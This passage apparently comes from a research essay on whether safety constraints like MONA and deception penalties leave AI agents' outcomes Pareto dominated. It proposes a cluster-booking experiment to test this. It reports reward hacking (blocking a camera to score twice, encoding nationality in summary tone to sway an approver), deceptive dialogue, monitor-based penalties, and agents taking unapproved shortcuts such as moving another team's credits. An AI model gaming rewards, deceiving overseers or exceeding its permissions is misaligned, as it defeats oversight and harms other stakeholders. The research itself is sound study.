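The rule in the last row dominates deciding by cash flow. It accepts everyone the cash-flow rule accepts, plus the remaining Welsh applicants, and earns the lender more. If it also accepted a seventh of the remaining English applicants, the lender would still get 0.6, and both groups would have a better chance of a loan than under the cash-flow rule. Deciding by nationality alone doesn't dominate the cash-flow rule, because some English applicants lose their loans.

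Whether this counts against the MONA agent depends on what the labels mean. The researchers call their labelling rule biased and prefer the 0.4 because it is fairer. If the labels record past prejudice rather than who repays, a lender gains nothing by matching them. If they predict repayment, the alternative is better for the people in the table, but it uses information the designers wanted to exclude, so it may not be available, as with race-specific cut-offs in college admissions.

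### The price of good approval

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original researchers' released data:

| Agent | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended | Fails |
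|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The constraint appears to reduce performance very little here, but the overseer's approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. *MONA* proves that when approval is based on the value of an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the expert's policy is the best one available, the agent loses no reward. A designer who lacks such an expert has to use lower-quality approval.

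Heath tested the kind of approval that an overseer might have to learn from examples. The agent's reward was one classifier's estimate of the probability of intended behaviour minus another's estimate of the probability of cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have needed more training. It also had little opportunity to cheat, because it failed at nearly everything.

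Approval based on actual outcomes brings the cheating back. In the loan environment, the original researchers approved each summary according to the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone revealed the applicant's nationality to that model.

*MONA* describes a "Pareto frontier" between an agent's capacity for excellent strategies that nobody anticipated and the strength of the evidence that its effects will be good. Both are properties of the system, so a point on that frontier could still be Pareto dominated for the people the system affects. The paper's example of what might be lost is AlphaGo's Move 37, a Go move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer who couldn't see its value would not have approved it. None of the three environments contains a strategy that is good for everyone but incomprehensible to the overseer,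 so the experiments can't measure how much people lose when an agent misses one.

### Training against deception

The war and betting games of Sahbane and colleagues specify payoffs for both players, so a reader can check them for dominance. But the published results include only whether each signaller deceived the target and whether its own play was optimal.

*Shielding*, the method that did find the honest policy in the betting game, starts from a policy the designer knows is honest. Whenever training produces a better policy, the program checks it for deception in every possible situation before adopting it. The betting game has only six situations, since there are three numbers and lying either helps or doesn't, but a real conversation has far too many to check.

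Two later studies of language models penalise deception instead of cutting the path to the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) simulates conversations, such as a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. It compares several measures of deception, including one that adds up every change in the listener's beliefs. Its own measure, *belief misalignment*, is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth.

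Suppose the house has a garage. The buyer starts out thinking this is 50% likely and assumes the seller tells the truth 95% of the time.

| What the seller says | Buyer's belief in a garage afterwards | Change in belief | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| There is a garage | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| There is no garage | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

A seller trained to minimise changes in the buyer's beliefs would stay silent about the garage, much as a no-change constraint would require, while a seller trained to reduce misalignment would tell the buyer about it. Training with the misalignment measure reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

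Abdulhai and colleagues also use a language model to estimate each side's reward from a conversation, which provides most of what a two-party test of dominance requires. A researcher could train sellers with penalties of different sizes and compare the pairs of rewards. If a smaller penalty left both buyer and seller better off, the larger one would be dominated. The 77.6% figure measures only deception, so researchers can't use it to test for dominance.

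Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, work with agents that use tools. The ordinary reward depends on what an evaluator sees at the end. A monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and describes any deception, and a verifier checks the monitor's claim. The agent is trained to maximise

$$R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$$

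where $R_{\text{obs}}$ is the reward based on the visible outcome, $V$ is the verifier's score for the monitor's claim, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

They prove that, with a perfect verifier, honesty is the best choice if the penalty for deception is larger than the deceptive policy's advantage in evaluation error. For example, suppose an honest policy looks worth 6 and is worth 6, while a deceptive one looks worth 9 but is worth 4. The evaluation overrates the deceptive policy by 5 and the honest one by 0, so an expected penalty above 5 is enough. Here, anything above 3 would also be enough, because the deceptive policy would then earn less than 6. If the verifier sometimes mistakes honest work for deception, a needlessly large penalty could give the agent more reason to avoid useful actions that look suspicious.

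This training beat the strongest alternative in tasks completed without deception, by 15.3% on question answering with a search tool and by 39.8% on a simulated shopping site. The gains held up when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. But an agent can improve on this measure either by completing more tasks or by deceiving less in the tasks it completes, so the measure doesn't isolate what the agent loses by being honest. It also leaves out how much the shopper, the seller and anyone else gained or lost.

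### When a rule helps an agent do its job

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) found that, in simulated search and rescue, a rule-bound agent completed more of its assigned tasks than an unconstrained one. The study tested several agents on the same 1,000 random maps, each a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims and five hazard zones. The user assigned the agent one victim, whom it had to reach within 45 units of time. An ordinary move took one unit, and a move into a hazard zone took six.

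The unconstrained agent went straight to its assigned victim. The rule-bound agent did the same but avoided hazard zones. A third, "dutiful" agent also avoided them and would pick up one extra victim if it could still reach the assigned one in time. The researchers then repeated the experiment without the hazard delays.

| Agent | Assigned tasks completed, with hazard delays | Without hazard delays |
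|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 72.6% | 100% |
| Rule-bound | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The delays produced the rule-bound agent's advantage. A direct route of 30 moves, four of them into hazards, takes $26 + 24 = 50$ units of time, so the unconstrained agent arrives too late. A detour of 40 ordinary moves gets there in time. The unconstrained agent ignored the delays when it chose its route, and the rule happened to correct that mistake. An agent that took the fastest route would reach the assigned victim whenever that was possible, so it would do at least as well as either agent.

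Without the delays, the rule-bound agent's policy was Pareto dominated if the stakeholders are the user and the victims. The unconstrained agent rescued the assigned victim on every map, and neither agent looked for the other victims, so nobody did better under the rule. The rule-bound agent failed 19% of tasks, probably mostly because the victim was inside a hazard zone. The five zones cover a similar share of the grid, at most a fifth and slightly less when they overlap. Entering a hazard zone hurt nobody in the simulation, so the rule had no benefit to offset these failures, though a real rule of this kind might protect the crew.

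This rule bans certain moves and is not a path-specific objective, so the result doesn't transfer directly. The dutiful agent followed the same rule and completed almost exactly as many assigned tasks, but with the delays in place it rescued more victims on average than any other agent. So some of the rule-bound agent's shortfall came from not using options that the rule allowed, not from the rule itself.

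Averages can also obscure which people are worse off. Another agent avoided hazards and stopped for extra victims without checking whether it could still reach the assigned one. Without delays, it rescued 1.36 victims per map but completed only 50.7% of its assigned tasks, and some people survived because it had abandoned the person it was sent to save.

### When the permitted route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to prevent a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. It can request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it used the shortcut.

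The agents used shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The rate was 15.7 percentage points higher when the official procedure could not succeed than in the matching runs where it could. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

An agent that obeys the rules has to fail when the official procedure is blocked, so these runs are a good place to look for dominated behaviour. Transferring the other team's credits might leave both teams better off if that team will never use them, but if it needs them, the transfer makes it worse off and the obedient agent's choice may be efficient. The benchmark's two scores don't measure the other team's outcome, so the same scores could come from either situation.

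### An experiment that could detect dominance

A better test could use a similar office task in which two teams share a computing cluster. The agent works for team A, whose job has to finish by Friday, but team B has booked the machines. The agent can wait, run a smaller job, ask B to move, or move B's booking itself. The booking is the delicate state, and the default is to leave it alone. A path-specific objective therefore gives the agent no credit for finishing A's job on machines it freed by moving B's booking.

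Before training, the researcher would write down how much each outcome is worth to A, to B and to any other team in the queue. B's interests should vary between runs. Sometimes B's job is urgent, sometimes B doesn't mind moving, and sometimes B would be glad to move because its job is out of date. The agents would get only partial information about which case they are in.

The researcher would then train agents on the same tasks with a path-specific objective, with a no-change constraint, and with A's reward alone. Other agents would maximise weighted sums of everyone's utilities, with different positive weights. If training works well, the outcomes these agents produce should lie on or near the Pareto frontier, making them strong alternatives for comparison. All the agents should have the same observations and amount of training.

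To check whether a constrained policy $\pi_c$ is dominated, let $u_i(\pi)$ be stakeholder $i$'s average utility under policy $\pi$, and look for a mixture of the other policies $\pi_j$ that everyone prefers:

$$\max_{p,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_j\, u_i(\pi_j) \ge u_i(\pi_c) + t \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of using policy $\pi_j$, and these probabilities add up to 1. If the largest possible $t$ is above zero, the constrained policy is strongly dominated. How the researcher scales each team's utility affects the size of $t$ but not its sign.

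Suppose the path-specific agent gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 5. One alternative gives A 7 and B 3, and another gives A 3 and B 9. Choosing between the two alternatives by coin toss gives A an average of 5 and B an average of 6, which is 1 more each, so $t = 1$.

Random variation between runs could produce a false result, especially if the researcher picks the best of many alternatives. The researcher should therefore choose the mixture using one set of runs and measure its advantage on a fresh set. If each team's utility has a standard deviation of 3 under every policy, 200 fresh runs per policy would give a standard error of about 0.26 for each team's gain, which is small enough to detect a gain of 1.

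A dominated result could still come from poor training rather than the constraint. Starting with problems as small as the ice-cream and career grids would help, because researchers can calculate the best policy under each objective exactly. The comparison should also include alternatives that a real designer could build. Designers who call a state delicate usually don't know B's true utility, so besides an agent trained on that utility, the comparison should include one that learns about B's interests only from what B says when asked.

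If the delicate state were a person's preferences instead of a booking, the researcher would have to score every outcome by both the preferences the person had before the agent influenced them and the preferences they had afterwards, and report whether the verdict changes.

An estimate of how often constraints lead to dominated choices in practice should use scenarios drawn from records of tasks people have given to agents. The estimate depends heavily on how often team B is glad to move, and a researcher who invents the scenarios also decides that.
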